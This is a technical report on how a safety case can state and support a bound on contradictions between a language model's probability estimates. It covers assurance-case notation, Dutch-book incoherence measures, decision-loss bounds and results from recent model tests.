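# Arguing in a safety case that an AI model's beliefs are consistent enough

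## Safety cases, probabilistic beliefs and the claim at issue

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The practice comes from industries in which a failure can kill people. It was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other fields, such as car manufacturing, health care and high-rise building, adopted it later. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to borrow it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research agenda in 2024.

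Some of the systems that safety cases have to cover act on probabilities. A language model reads a document and returns a probability, and other software then publishes a statement, blocks a payment or asks a person to check, depending on whether the probability passes a threshold. Any argument that the whole system is safe depends on those probabilities, but language models often give probabilities that contradict each other. This raises the questions of whether a safety case can include the claim that such contradictions stay below a stated size, what evidence would support that claim, and where a reviewer of the safety case could challenge it.

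### How a safety case is built

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of what somebody observed or did, such as a test report or a design document. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. It is usually a tree, with one overall claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom.

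*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for making such arguments more rigorous, gives an example from software testing. Three narrower claims support the claim that a test process is sound: the test oracle (the means of judging whether an outcome is correct) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software that will actually run. Even if all three are true, something else could make the process unsound, so the argument also needs a statement that nothing else does. This statement is a side-claim, also called a warrant. A side-claim gives the reason why the items beneath a claim are enough to support it, and it needs evidence of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby want the narrower claims and the side-claim together to entail the claim above them. Where they do not, the developer should mark the gap, if necessary with an unsupported side-claim that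 stays in the tree as a reminder.

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a later summary of the method, adds a distinction between what a test measured and the useful claim it is meant to support. A test report directly supports only a claim about what the testers measured. A separate step, with its own side-claim, must connect that to the useful claim. For example, a developer may have measured that a model's answers to a few hundred test questions hardly contradicted one another, but the useful claim is about decisions the system has yet to make.

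Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is one of two common notations for drawing the tree. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Claims appear as rectangles called goals, the reasoning between goals as parallelograms called strategies, and references to evidence as circles called solutions. Other symbols hold context, justifications and assumptions. An assumption in GSN is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, so a developer who enters "the test questions resemble those in operation" as an assumption need not give evidence for it.

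The British firm Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has only the three elements in its name. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* treats the argument element as optional where the intended readers will understand without it how the claim is supported. Bloomfield and Rushby use a variant of CAE. A diagram in GSN or CAE makes it easier for readers to see what to dispute, but the notation doesn't make an argument true, as the GSN standard states explicitly.

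A specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument is a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim false, for instance a set of flatly contradictory answers in the operating logs of a model that its developer calls coherent. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence: perhaps the developer trained the model on the test questions. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference, such that the premises could hold and the conclusion fail. Tests that used one wording, offered in support of a claim about users who choose their own, would be open to it. (Usage varies. Bloomfield and Rushby also apply "undercutting" to evidence that is too weak for its claim.)

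Under the same method, the developer must either refute each defeater or accept it on the record as a residual doubt (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*). Until the developer has done this for every defeater, the case is incomplete and its top claim lacks support.

### What counts as a model's belief

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) treats the probability a language model gives to a statement as a latent quantity, which can't be read from the model's weights and can only be estimated from its behaviour. The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. Another is to ask a yes/no question and read off the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next token, a token being the word or fragment of a word that it produces at each step. A third is to ask the same question many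 times and count how often the same answer comes back. Each method has a weakness. For example, a stated number is useful only if the model can report its own uncertainty, and counting answers assumes that they vary because the model is uncertain about the world, not merely because of randomness in how the software picks tokens.

The methods can give very different results. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put 480 pairs of questions, each about a statement and its negation, to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. With first-token probabilities, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. With stated probabilities, it rejected both in only 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. The two tests used the same weights and questions but differed in the answer format and in how the experimenters obtained the number.

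A credence is the probability a model gives to a statement when asked by a specified method. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs. This distinction matters little for a safety case, because the software acts on the number it receives whether or not that number reflects a true belief. A safety case is concerned with decision-relevant credences, meaning those that can change which action the system takes or recommends. A developer who tests stated probabilities but deploys a system that uses token probabilities has therefore not tested the credences the system acts on.

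### A contradiction, and what it does to a decision

Li and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the statement that a certain claim is supported and 0.6 to the statement that the same claim is not supported. Exactly one of these statements is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3.

Credences on a set of related statements are coherent if at least one probability distribution fits them all, and no distribution fits these two. The smallest change that makes them coherent lowers each by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45. This 0.15 is the incoherence level, the smallest number such that moving every credence by at most that amount can make the whole set coherent. It also equals the arbitrage profit, the gain per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. For a statement and its negation, the incoherence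 level is always half the difference between the sum of the two credences and 1.

Suppose a publisher's software releases a claim when the model's probability that it is supported is at least 0.5. When prompted for the probability that the claim is supported, the model outputs 0.7, so the software releases the claim. If the prompt instead requests the probability that the claim is not supported, the model outputs 0.6, which implies a 0.4 probability of support, and the software holds the claim back. The decision therefore depends on how the question is worded, as it would at any threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.7. At a threshold of 0.9, the software holds the claim back under either wording, so a contradiction of the same size doesn't affect the decision.

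The problem also arises in Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text. Li and colleagues tested it on the same 480 pairs. In 32 of them, both probabilities were above one half or both were below it, so a system with a threshold of one half would have accepted or rejected both a statement and its negation.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherence is easily confused with accuracy and calibration. Accuracy, in its simplest form, is how often the answer to which a model gives the highest probability is right. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70 per cent of the statements to which it gives 0.7 turn out to be true. A model can do badly on any one of these three properties and well on the other two.

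Li and colleagues give an example of a model whose credences are coherent and calibrated but not accurate. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, and the model always answers 1/3 when asked whether a given label applies and 2/3 when asked whether it does not. These credences are calibrated because one in three of the single-label statements is true, but they are useless because they are the same for every item.

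A model's credences in a statement and its negation can add up to 1, and the model can always favour the right answer, without being calibrated. For example, a model might give 0.6 to every true statement and 0.4 to its negation. The statements it gives 0.6 would then be true every time, but in a calibrated model they would be true six times in ten.

Coherence can also fail on its own, so a calibration report is not enough to establish it. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are supported. Asked whether a claim is supported, the model says 0.8 every time. Asked whether it is not supported, the model says 0 for the 80 supported claims and 1 for the other 20. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, and the answer the model favours is right for 80 claims under the first wording and all 100 under the second. But the two credences for each claim should add up to 1, and they add up to 0.8 for the 80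 supported claims and 1.8 for the other 20. Calibration is measured across many claims, so it can miss contradictions between the model's answers about a single claim.

Models with more coherent forecasts also tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by the coherence of their forecasts of share returns and by their accuracy, measured as the mean squared difference between forecast probability and outcome. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. This offers some reassurance to a buyer choosing between models, but it does not replace measuring the model under review.

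Coherence is useful in a safety case because checking it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Andrews and Sarkar could measure it for forecasts of share returns up to ten years ahead, whose accuracy and calibration nobody can yet measure. But coherent beliefs can still be wrong. As they point out, a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by precisely 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. A claim of safety therefore needs other support besides a claim of coherence.

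### The claim in full

"The model is coherent" is too vague to go into a safety case, and for current language models, taken literally, it is usually false. A usable version has five parts:

> In this use, when the model is asked about this set of events in these ways, its incoherence level exceeds ε in at most a fraction q of decisions, with stated confidence.

The publisher's version of the claim might be that, when the model checks health leaflets before release, the incoherence level exceeds 0.05 in at most 1 per cent of decisions, with 95 per cent confidence. These figures are invented for illustration. The claim covers the statements "supported", "not supported" and "contradicted by the source", asked through the software's two question templates with stated probabilities.

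The use comes first because a safety case holds only for "a given application in a given operating environment", according to the definition quoted by Feakins and colleagues. The use determines which credences are decision-relevant and where the thresholds lie. It also determines what counts as one decision, which must be defined for a share of decisions to have any meaning.

The event set is the list of logically related statements whose credences the assessor checks against one another. The claim has to include it because adding statements to the list can raise the incoherence level but never lower it. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave 0.4000 to a share's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to its falling in the adjoining range, and 0.8167 to its falling in either. Any two of these credences are compatible, but the three together are inconsistent because the third should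 be the sum of the first two, 0.7833. The incoherence level is about 0.011. A developer who left out the combined range would have reported zero. Making the list too short is therefore the easiest way to make the claim come out true, and a reviewer would do well to check the list first.

Ways of asking can differ in the wording, the method of reading off the probability and whatever else the prompt contains. When Andrews and Sarkar asked their main test model, GPT-OSS-120B, about all 14 events in a single query, the incoherence nearly disappeared. When they asked about one event at a time and added a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, incoherence rose significantly above its usual level. A figure measured with one of these ways of asking gives almost no evidence about a system that uses the other.

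The bound needs two numbers. The tolerance, ε, is the highest incoherence level the safety case allows, and the exceedance rate, q, is the share of decisions in operation whose incoherence level is above ε. An average can mislead, though it would be simpler. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the sum of the two credences in a pair differed from 1 by 0.064 on average for Jev and by 0.122 for Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities, so Jev looks about twice as good. Yet the difference was more than 0.1, which is an incoherence level above 0.05, in 19.0 per cent of Jev's pairs and only 11.9 per cent of Qwen's. Qwen's contradictions were rarer but much larger. Which model is safer depends on how large a contradiction the decision can tolerate, so ε has to be set on that basis.

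The last part, confidence, is the degree of belief that the rest of the sentence is true. It differs from a credence, which is the probability the model assigns to one statement in one case, and from q, which is a frequency over many decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby provide the pattern in an example based on the statistical testing of nuclear software. Their top claim gives a probability of failure on demand and the confidence in that figure. The analyst first supports the claim with "Passed N tests". When challenged, the analyst changes this to N successive demands without failure and no other failures seen, and adds a side-claim that the statistical model of testing is valid and correctly applied. The confidence figure then covers only the uncertainty that comes from running a finite number of tests. Doubts about the oracle and the test procedure go into a separate branch of the argument,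 with its own evidence.

Replacing "failure on demand" with "incoherence above ε" gives the claim set out above. The quantity comes from Andrews and Sarkar and the form of the bound from Bloomfield and Rushby, but neither pair proposes combining them. As with failure on demand, 95 per cent confidence based on a count of sampled decisions allows for an unlucky sample. It does not allow for an event set that omits the statement on which the model contradicts itself, or for users who phrase their questions in ways the developer never tried, so side-claims must address those possibilities.

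## Theory: how incoherence is measured and what a bound on it guarantees

The incoherence level comes from a theory of betting that treats each credence as a price. If a model gives a statement a credence of 0.7, a bettor may buy or sell a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of purchases and sales that earns the bettor a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that credences on a finite set of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

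If a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, the bettor sells half a ticket on each and collects 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.15.

### The linear program and its dual

The theorem alone gives a yes or a no. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses it that way, as a test that a model passes or fails, because a bettor who doubles every stake doubles the profit. To compare degrees of incoherence, somebody has to fix the size of the bets. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to 1, counting a stake as the number of tickets bought or sold, and look for the highest profit the bettor can guarantee. This is the arbitrage profit. It is the solution of a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly:

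Choose stakes b₁, …, bₙ with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1 to maximize the lowest payoff across all possible outcomes. Event i, with credence pᵢ, adds bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the payoff if it happens and −bᵢpᵢ if it does not.

A negative stake is a sale. The possible outcomes are the most specific cases that the events distinguish. Each of Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events about a share's return on one day is made up of one or more of the same four ranges, so there are only four outcomes to check.

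Every linear program is paired with another, called its dual, that has the same optimal value. The dual of this one finds a probability distribution that minimizes the largest gap between any credence and the corresponding probability. That minimum is the incoherence level defined in the previous section.

To prove that the two values are equal, we can treat the bet as a game between the bettor and an opponent who picks the outcome. Letting the opponent pick a probability distribution over outcomes instead changes nothing, because an average payoff is never below the lowest payoff. By the minimax theorem, making the opponent choose first also changes nothing. The bettor then does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose credence is furthest from the probability the opponent's distribution gives it, and earns that gap on average. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that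 makes the largest gap as small as possible.

In Andrews and Sarkar's share example, the credences are 0.4000 and 0.3833 in two adjoining ranges and 0.8167 in the two combined. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either range, the bettor receives a third and owes a third. If it falls in neither, nobody pays anything. The bettor keeps 0.0111 in every case. Raising the first two credences and lowering the third by the same amount, 0.0111 each, makes them add up, and no smaller change would do.

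A list of bets gives a lower bound on the incoherence level, and a probability distribution close to the credences gives an upper bound. If the developer supplies both and the bounds are equal, the reviewer can confirm the level by arithmetic without trusting the developer's software.

### Other ways to size the bets

Limiting the total stake is one convention among several. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) measure each bet by its stake, by the most the bookmaker could lose on it or by the most the gambler could lose on it. They then combine the bets by taking either the sum or the largest of these amounts. Suppose a bookmaker gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its complement. The incoherence is 0.1 using the sum of the stakes and 0.2 using the largest stake. The four remaining combinations give values from 0.17 to 0.5. The same contradiction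 can therefore yield figures that differ by a factor of five, so a tolerance can't be interpreted unless the safety case names the convention.

One reason to measure a bet's size by its stake is that small errors then get small scores. If a model gives a credence of 0.001 to something impossible, its incoherence measured against the stake is 0.001. Measured against what the bookmaker could lose, its incoherence is 1, the same as for a credence of 0.9, and it drops to 0 only when the credence is exactly 0. A tolerance on that scale would reject harmless rounding errors. Schervish and colleagues concede that they have no practical interpretation of the stake-based measure, whereas the other two measures correspond to the money each party must set aside to cover a loss. *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) partly addresses this by proving that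 the guaranteed loss with total stake 1 equals the smallest possible value of the largest change to any credence when the credences are made coherent. Computer scientists had proposed that measure without reference to betting.

De Bona and Finger also examine a proposal by the philosopher Julia Staffel, which limits each stake separately. The original version allowed only stakes of −1, 0 or 1, and they show that this leaves some incoherent credences with no Dutch book against them. If stakes can take any value from −1 to 1, the guaranteed loss equals the total change needed to reach coherence, which is 0.0334 for the share example. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, which compares the main proposals, argues that one Dutch-book measure and a matching distance best gauge how incoherent a set of credences is overall. But if a decision in a safety case depends on a single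 credence, the developer needs to know how far that credence might have to move, and the largest change limits this directly. The total change also tends to grow with the number of statements tested, so a tolerance on it would become stricter merely because the developer tested more of them.

### Converting published figures

Most logical checks are equations in which credences are added and subtracted. If an equation linking k credences fails by an amount d, at least one of them must change by d/k or more to make it hold. The incoherence level is therefore at least d/k, and it is exactly d/k unless another relation in the event set, or the requirement that credences stay between 0 and 1, forces a larger change. This rule applies to most of the figures that studies report.

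| What a study reports | Incoherence level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credences p and n in a statement and its negation | Half the difference between p + n and 1 | 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.1 |
| Two credences in one statement, asked in two wordings | Half the difference between them | 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.15 |
| Credences in two exclusive events and in their union | A third of the difference between the sum and the union | 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 give 0.0111 |
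| Credences in k outcomes, exactly one of which occurs | The difference between their sum and 1, divided by k | Four outcomes that sum to 1.2 give 0.05 |
| Total change T across n credences | Between T/n and T | 0.0334 across three gives between 0.0111 and 0.0334 |

Two measures in recent use need more care. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, keep the bettor's profit finite by letting the prices move. They treat the model's credences as the opening prices of an automatic market maker. A bettor who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the statement turns out to be true. For a statement and its negation, the highest profit the bettor can guarantee is

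> V = −2 log(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110 per cent chance of winning an American presidential election. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, give a V of about 0.01 and an incoherence level, in the terms used here, of 0.05.

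V grows with the square of the contradiction, so it does not convert to the incoherence level by a fixed multiple. Credences of 0.5 and 0.51 score only 0.0001. V is also stricter near 0 and 1. For small contradictions, the incoherence level is roughly the square root of V × p(1 − p), so the threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a level of 0.05 when p is near 0.5 but about 0.03 when p is near 0.9. Paleka and colleagues intend this strictness. They find it counter-intuitive that linear measures give the same score to 0.5 and 0.6 as to 0.89 and 0.01, two pairs whose totals both differ from 1 by 0.1. But the linear measure is the relevant one for a choice between two actions with fixed consequences, as the derivation below shows. Contradictions near 0 and 1 often matter more because the stakes there are higher, and a developer can account for the stakes separately.

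Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compares a model's direct answer with one assembled from its answers to smaller questions. In one test item, newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and each newspaper is either careful or careless. The model gives a probability that the plant will close, a probability for each kind of newspaper, and a probability of closure given each kind. By the law of total probability, the direct answer should equal the average of the two conditional answers, weighted by the probabilities of the two kinds. Potash measures the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and calls it the residual. Multiplying a small residual by p(1 − p) converts it to a difference in probability. A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 per cent, but only 0.9 points near 90 per cent. Because log-odds grow without limit in size as p approaches 0 or 1, Potash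 first moves all answers into the range from 0.01 to 0.99.

The difference in probability is not the incoherence level either. In the textile item, the correct answers are 0.258 for careful, 0.742 for careless, 0.114 for closure given careful and 0.374 for closure given careless, which together imply a probability of closure of 0.307. Suppose a model gets all of these parts right but answers 0.35 when asked directly for the probability of closure. The residual is about 0.2 and the difference in probability is 0.043, but changing each of the five answers by 0.019 is enough to restore coherence. With a total stake of 1, the bettor can guarantee a gain of less than this, only 0.013, because a bet on a conditional credence lapses if the condition is false.

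The largest change and the arbitrage profit agree for ordinary credences but differ for conditional ones. De Bona and Finger explain that people still use the arbitrage profit because it can be computed with a linear program, while finding the largest change becomes a harder problem in which software can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best. But the arbitrage profit can be small even when a credence has a large error, if its condition is improbable. If a system's decision depends on a conditional credence, its developer should report the largest change or keep conditional questions out of the event set.

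Potash asks some items in three wordings and treats each residual as the sum of a persistent part, which belongs to the item, and noise, which varies with the wording. Residuals of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 would suggest pure noise, while three residuals of 0.3 would suggest persistent incoherence. To estimate the persistent part across many items, Potash averages the three residuals for each item, squares the averages and takes their mean, then subtracts a third of the variance between wordings to remove the noise that remains after averaging. The square root of the result is the persistent residual. Andrews and Sarkar point out that averaging several answers before computing arbitrage profit can lower the profit but never raise it. A system that asks once and acts is exposed to both the noise and the persistent part, so its safety case needs a figure computed without averaging.

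### What a bound is worth in a decision

Suppose a system can either act or hold back, and one event determines which is better. Compared with holding back, acting gains G if the event happens and loses C if it doesn't. If the event has probability x, the expected gain from acting is xG − (1 − x)C. This equals (G + C)(x − t), where t = C/(G + C), so the system should act when its credence in the event is at least t.

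Let p be the credence the system uses, and p* the probability of the same event in the nearest coherent credences. If the incoherence level is at most ε, then p and p* differ by at most ε. They recommend different actions only if t lies between them, in which case p* is within ε of t. Judged by p*, the wrong choice loses (G + C) × |p* − t|. The loss is therefore at most

> ε × (G + C),

or the tolerance multiplied by the sum of what acting rightly gains and what acting wrongly costs. If p is further than ε from the threshold, incoherence costs nothing, because p* recommends the same action. The derivation assumes that the developer has set the threshold at t. A badly placed threshold causes losses of its own, which coherence does not limit.

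Two invented cases show how much the stakes matter. A help desk's software decides whether to send an automatic reply. A right reply saves £2 and a wrong one costs £6, so the threshold is 0.75. With ε = 0.05, incoherence costs at most 0.05 × £8 = £0.40 per decision. A hospital's software decides whether a drug order can skip the pharmacist's check. Skipping the check saves £20 if the order is safe and does harm valued at £2 million if it isn't. The same ε allows a loss of about £100,000 per decision. The loss can be that large if the model merely gives a credence of 1 that an order is safe when the nearest coherent credence is 0.95. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore can't be the standard for both systems, and whoever accepts the risk has to decide whether either loss is tolerable.

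Developers can also start from an acceptable loss and calculate the ε it requires. To keep the loss below £1 per decision, the help desk needs ε to be at most 0.125, while the hospital needs about 0.0000005. Andrews and Sarkar calculate that rounding answers to four decimal places can by itself produce an arbitrage profit of 0.00005, a hundred times the hospital's limit. No test that rounds answers this way could support the hospital's claim, so its safety case would need another basis, such as keeping the pharmacist's check.

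The claim also allows the level to exceed ε in a fraction q of decisions, where the loss can be as large as the greater of G and C. The average loss per decision is then at most ε(G + C) plus q times the greater of G and C. If q is 1 per cent, the second term adds 6 pence to the help desk's bound and £20,000 to the hospital's.

When the main danger is acting wrongly, a developer can use the bound to set a safety margin. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates the statistician Peter Walley's result that a set of probability intervals avoids a guaranteed loss exactly when at least one coherent set of credences fits inside them. If the incoherence level is at most ε, a coherent set fits inside the intervals from p − ε to p + ε, where p is the model's credence. So if the threshold for acting is t and the software acts only when p is at least t + ε, the nearest coherent credence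 also favours acting. This margin makes the software hold back more often than it should.

### From coherence to accuracy

All of these bounds evaluate a decision using the nearest coherent credences, which can themselves be wrong. A theorem about scoring rules takes actual outcomes into account. A scoring rule assigns a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper, as squared error is, if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. The philosopher Levinstein describes how to derive a proper measure of inaccuracy by taking the losses from the wrong choices a credence might lead to and averaging them over a range of possible stakes.

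*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower penalty in every possible outcome. No coherent forecast can be beaten in this way. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, credits the result to Predd and colleagues, who assumed that the scoring rule is continuous. He replaces that assumption with a weaker one and proves that it is the weakest that suffices.

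The credences of 0.7 and 0.6 in a statement and its negation illustrate the theorem. If the statement is true, their squared errors add up to 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, while those of the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 add up to 0.405. If the statement is false, the totals are 0.65 and 0.605. The coherent pair does better by 0.045 either way. With an incoherence level of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the same correction would reduce the total error by only 0.005, so under a tight tolerance such a correction can improve accuracy only slightly.

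The theorem compares an incoherent forecast with a well-chosen coherent one, so it does not rank two models. Suppose one model gives a true statement 0.9 and its negation 0.2, an incoherence level of 0.05, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The second model is coherent but far less accurate. Philosophers have looked for a more general reason to prefer less incoherence. According to Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel shows that incoherent credences can always be nudged towards coherence in some way that makes them more accurate and also reduces the guaranteed loss. Konek thinks the argument needs a small adjustment before it shows that such a nudge makes credences better guides to action. The result does not cover every way of reducing incoherence, so a developer who lowers a model's incoherence level by whatever method is convenient still has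 to measure its accuracy afterwards.

The bound also does not protect against a model that is coherent but wrong. If the hospital's model is certain that every drug order is safe and that none is unsafe, the bound on the loss from incoherence is 0, yet every unsafe order does £2 million of harm. Training for coherence can also reduce accuracy. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, the training rewarded correct answers to factual questions and penalised guaranteed losses, but it did not score the credences used in the bets for accuracy. In two of the four runs, the credences stopped tracking the truth. He found two forms of this failure: credences that were all 0.5, and extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the facts. A reviewer should therefore check that training for coherence did not make the model less accurate.

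### Errors along a chain of inferences

Some systems reach a conclusion in many steps, and small contradictions can add up along the way. Dragonevskiy bounds their effect for chains in which each step relies on the previous conclusion and on up to m side premises. Call 1 minus a credence the doubt. In coherent credences, the doubt about a conclusion is never greater than the sum of the doubts about its premises. Suppose the model may break this rule by up to δ at each step, and its doubt about each side premise is at most e. After n steps,

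> doubt about the conclusion ≤ doubt about the starting point + n(m × e + δ).

With δ = 0 this is a classical result that Dragonevskiy credits to Ernest Adams, a philosopher of logic.

Suppose an argument has ten steps with one side premise each, the model gives 0.99 to the starting point and to every side premise, and δ is 0.005. The doubt about the conclusion is at most 0.01 + 10 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.16, so the model's credence in it is at least 0.84. Without contradictions it would be at least 0.89. The bound holds however the premises are related. Assuming that all eleven were independent would raise the 0.89 only slightly, to 0.895, the probability that all of them were true.

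In this example, the slack δ is three times the tolerance ε, because each step links three credences, and if each may be off by ε, the rule can fail by up to 3ε. A tolerance of 0.01 then gives δ = 0.03, and the model's credence in the conclusion is guaranteed only to be at least 0.59. At ε = 0.05, the bound on the doubt exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

A developer whose system reasons in steps gets a stronger guarantee from testing the whole chain as one event set than from testing each step separately. A single set of coherent credences must then lie within ε of all the model's credences at once, and the errors add up to 12ε instead of 30ε. The credence in the conclusion is at least 0.77 for ε = 0.01 and at least 0.29 for ε = 0.05.

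The bound detects only a model that accepts every premise but still doubts the conclusion, such as the conclusion that an order is dangerous. Dragonevskiy adds that overconfidence in a conclusion also exposes a model to a guaranteed loss. That holds only if other statements in the event set put an upper limit on the conclusion's probability, because a conclusion can be true even when the premises offered for it are false.

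### New information and new wordings

A model's incoherence may be within tolerance before it reads a document and exceed it afterwards. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that updating by Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising probabilities, can make incoherent credences more incoherent, depending on the data. Suppose that before an alarm sounds, a model gives 0.05 to "alarm and fault", 0.05 to "alarm and no fault", and 0.08 to "alarm". The first two should add up to the third, and the incoherence level is about 0.007. When the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule divides each of the first two by 0.08, which gives 0.625 for a fault and 0.625 for no fault, and the level rises to 0.125. The less probable the evidence, the more this division magnifies the incoherence. Language models do not necessarily update this way, but a developer who tests a model without documents and deploys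 it with them has no theoretical basis for assuming that the test result still holds, especially for rare events.

Theory also gives a reason to expect contradictions between wordings. Dragonevskiy imagines training text written by two equally common kinds of author, one asserting a statement and the other denying it, each in a recognisable style. A model that learned this text perfectly would give the statement a higher credence when the question is in the style of those who assert it. If the two credences are 0.6 and 0.4, the model can be coherent within each style and still have an incoherence level of 0.1 across them. Dragonevskiy argues that this difference isn't reasonable, even though style is evidence about the author, because the user's choice of wording is no evidence about whether the statement is true. More data or a larger model would not remove the effect, because the training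 objective includes no comparison of answers across wordings. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows why an assessor should include several wordings of each statement in the event set.

### How much checking is possible

Adding events to the set can't lower its incoherence level, because the bettor can ignore the extra bets. A developer who leaves out statements that seem to contradict nothing may therefore understate the model's incoherence, as an example from De Bona and Finger shows. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "A and B", 0.5 to "A and not B", and 0.8 to "A". The first two statements are mutually exclusive, but their probabilities add up to 1.1, which gives them an incoherence level of 0.05. The credence in "A" is compatible with either of the others alone and isn't part of any minimal contradictory group, but including it doubles the level to 0.1.

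Checks on small groups of statements can miss far more than this. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.5 to each of ten possible causes of a fault, only one of which can be present. Any two of these credences add up to 1, so every check of two statements passes. All ten add up to 5, and the incoherence level is 0.4. Checks of three statements would reveal only part of it, a level of 0.17.

The remedy is to check all the credences together, but this quickly becomes difficult as statements are added. Thirty unrelated statements can be true or false in more than a billion combinations, each a possible outcome in the linear program. Deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large instance, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This result concerns the worst case, and De Bona and Finger report that methods which generate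 outcomes only as needed can handle thousands of probabilities. They also note that if m credences are coherent, a distribution over at most m + 1 outcomes is enough to prove it, so a reviewer may have only a short proof to verify even when the check was large.

By contrast, checking groups of a fixed size remains manageable. Dragonevskiy shows that for groups of at most k statements, the work grows only as a power of the length of the list. A list of 1,000 statements has about 166 million groups of three, but each takes very little computation to check. Somebody also has to establish how the statements are logically related, which is easy for ranges of a share's return and much harder for sentences in ordinary language.

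A developer can therefore claim coherence on a short, well-structured set of events after checking the whole set. A deployed model may have to judge an open-ended range of things, and a claim about that range has to state the size of the check, for instance "an incoherence level of at most 0.05 on every group of up to three statements from this list". A reviewer of that claim should ask whether the decision ever depends on more than three statements at once.

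## Controlled tests: how incoherent current models are, and what reduces it

Four preprints from September and October 2026, none of them peer reviewed, report controlled tests of incoherence in language models. They cover forecasts of share returns, labels for short texts, simple facts, and inference about hidden causes. A study by Paleka and colleagues was peer reviewed and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but it tested models from 2024. None of these results can replace a test of a developer's own system, because each study used only a few kinds of question.

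### How large the contradictions are

Andrews and Sarkar gave models the last 60 daily returns of a share, without the company's name, and asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. They did this for 100 stock-days (a stock-day is one company's shares on one trading day) and asked 365,100 questions in total, including all the variations described below. The dates run from August to December 2025, after the release of their main test model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes.

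Of the 15 models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest mean incoherence level, at 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199. Accuracy varied far less, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, so the models would have looked similar to a buyer who compared only their accuracy. Even GPT-OSS-120B was well above its mean on some stock-days. Its incoherence level was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6.

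Li and colleagues used 160 items with three possible labels each, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of them, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The other 60 are medical research questions with passages from the relevant paper. For each label, they asked separately whether it applies and whether it does not. With first-token probabilities, the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's two credences differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. The average gap was 0.122 with stated probabilities, and 0.064 for Jev, the model built to return probabilities.

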